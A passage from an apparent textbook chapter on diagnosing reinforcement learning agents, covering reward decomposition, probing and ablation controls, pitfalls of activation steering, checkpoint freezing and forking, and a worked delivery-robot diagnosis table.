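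In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the method to actor-critic agents and used it to find faults. They compared the predictions for each kind of reward with the returns the agent actually received. In the lunar landing task, most of the predictions matched, but the one for landing safely was wrong just after touchdown. The simulator gave the landing reward only after a delay of many steps, and the agent's observations didn't change during that delay, so its predictions couldn't reflect how soon the reward would come. Adding a measure of the time since the lander had stopped made the predictions much better.

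MacGlashan and colleagues also tested a diagnosis by changing a penalty during training. A simulated walking robot often stood still early in training, and its value estimates suggested that the penalty for falling was discouraging it from trying to walk. The researchers reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01, then gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly more early progress than robots with a constant penalty.

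A large component value may have little effect on the choice, because the robot may expect the same reward whichever way it goes. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence* by how much removing it would change the direction in which training pushes the agent's action.

Reward decomposition explains the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. If the door's tips are really worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, the locker is better by 0.2, but the table still lists the tips as a reason to choose the door. The estimates also may not determine the action. In the lunar landing task, the agent sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, although a crash could only bring a penalty. Forcing that estimate to stay negative made the predictions more sensible but didn't improve the agent's performance. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between estimates and actions is weaker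 when an actor learns from observed returns.

### Reading a signal and testing its use

In a single network without labelled options, researchers often start by training a probe to predict the active sub-policy from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, because the network may just be carrying along information from its input.

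*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) gives an example from language models that had to decide whether to ask the user a question or act at once. Probes of the activations predicted the decision with a score of about 1.0, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But for the Qwen models, a classifier that used only features of the prompt already scored 0.93 to 0.99, so the probes added little.

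The choice of test data can also inflate a probe's score. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes probes for hidden task information in reinforcement learning agents. Some scored well on the agents' own play mainly because the agents spent most of their time in a narrow range of states. When the researchers used data from random play instead, the probes failed to find the information in ten more tasks.

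Removing a signal is a stronger test than reading it with a probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a network's activations and measured the effect on behaviour. They found that how easily a probe could read a property didn't indicate how much the property mattered to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can accurately read properties a model doesn't need.

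Removing anything from a network can disrupt it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions from the activations for comparison. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds two controls: an edit that changes nothing and an edit towards the wrong target. If random edits send the robot to the locker as often as removing its "door" signal does, we learn little about that signal. If the robot keeps going to the door after the signal is removed, it may still have been using the signal before, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

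### When an edit creates the behaviour

Steering means changing activations to push an agent towards a chosen behaviour, as when researchers sent the maze agent to a new place by changing one activation. But the edit may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, and the network may then produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can put a network in an abnormal state, even without large numbers. Suppose a network has two activations, and its normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each number is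 within its usual range.

An edit that puts the network in an unusual state isn't necessarily a problem, because the unusual part of the change may not affect the rest of the network. But it may also activate a pathway that has no role in ordinary behaviour, in which case a successful edit supports the wrong explanation of that behaviour.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so any edit that relied on them had worked for the wrong reason. In one task, the models had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she", and Liu and Chen trained edits to produce the other answer. For the kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from the hidden pathways. Edits that worked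 for the wrong reason tended to leave the edited activations no further from normal than other successful edits did, so checking for unusual activations at the point of the edit didn't expose them.

Liu and Chen got a better check by limiting neurons later in the network to the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons had left their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

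These experiments show that edits can mislead, but not how often they do in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits did so in one grammar task with one restricted kind of edit. Liu and Chen treat these edits as candidates for further study.

### Freezing and forking

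An agent that is still learning can change during a test, as Schaul and colleagues' measurements of policy churn show. Researchers therefore test a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent, with all learning turned off. They also have to decide whether to leave random exploration on.

Freezing helps show what an agent does now. To find out what made it that way, researchers can fork its training by continuing from two identical copies and changing one thing in one of them. Researchers did this in the FourRooms test of exploration, where they copied even the state of the random number generator.

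*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used forks to investigate why agents learn badly from another agent's experience. The researchers froze a well-trained DQN agent and let it keep playing. A copy with the same starting weights continued to learn, but only from the frozen agent's games. The copy's performance collapsed even though it had started out as good as the frozen agent, so a poor starting point couldn't be the cause.

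The researchers then replaced the copy's Q-learning with Sarsa, which doesn't take a maximum. Choosing actions by the resulting values still led to a collapse, so the maximum in Q-learning couldn't be the whole explanation.

A single fork can mislead because small differences between the copies grow as they have different experiences. In *When Do Options Help?*, restoring exploration helped only 211 of the 350 agents with four options, so a researcher who forked just one of them would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no benefit. A fork also measures the effect of a change from that checkpoint onwards, and the same change might have had a different effect earlier in training.

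### Diagnosing the delivery robot

Suppose the robot has an explicit selector and a discount of 0.9, and it keeps driving to the door, the destination of sub-policy B. Its designers expected the selector to choose A, which drives to the locker, because A should be worth 5.40 and B 4.78. They freeze the robot and confirm from its recorded choices that the selector is picking B. This rules out the possibility that the selector picks A but A drives to the wrong place.

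Next, they force A and B in turn from the depot and average the returns, using the robot's own discount, since a different one could reverse the ranking. They then compare these true values with the robot's estimates. Each of three possible faults gives a different pattern:

| Fault | A, true value | B, true value | A, estimate | B, estimate | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad estimate | 5.40 | 4.78 | 5.40 | 5.50 | Correct B's estimate: the robot picks A |
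| Bad selector | 5.40 | 4.78 | 5.40 | 4.78 | Raise A's estimate far above B's: the robot still picks B |
| Bad sub-policy | 3.94 | 4.78 | 3.94 | 4.78 | Replace A with a direct route: its true value rises to 5.40 |

In the last row, A takes a detour and reaches the locker on the 5th step instead of the 2nd. The selector's choice of the door is correct, given the sub-policies it has. Someone who looked only at the estimates would find them correct and might wrongly blame the selector for not choosing the locker. One can identify A's detour as the fault by comparing A's true value with that of a known good route.

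If customers are home only 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the designers would need about 60 trips with B for the gap of 0.62 to be twice the standard error.

Several faults can also occur together. If the designers repair A's detour, the selector's estimate for A is still 3.94, so the robot keeps choosing the door. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate will rise above 4.78 only after nine more trips with A. The designers should therefore repeat the whole comparison after each repair.

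If a trained actor makes the choice instead, finding that the critic overrates the door doesn't prove that this error caused the actor to prefer it. To test that, the designers could train several pairs of copies from a checkpoint saved before the preference formed. In each pair, one copy would learn from the usual critic and the other from Monte Carlo values. If the copies trained on Monte Carlo values consistently came to prefer the locker, the critic's errors would be the likely cause.

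A single network with no labelled options is harder to diagnose because the designers can't switch on A. They can drive the robot along the locker route themselves, but this measures the value of the route, not of any sub-policy in the network. To find out whether the network could take that route by itself, they would have to edit the network to steer it there, with controls for the size and direction of the edit.
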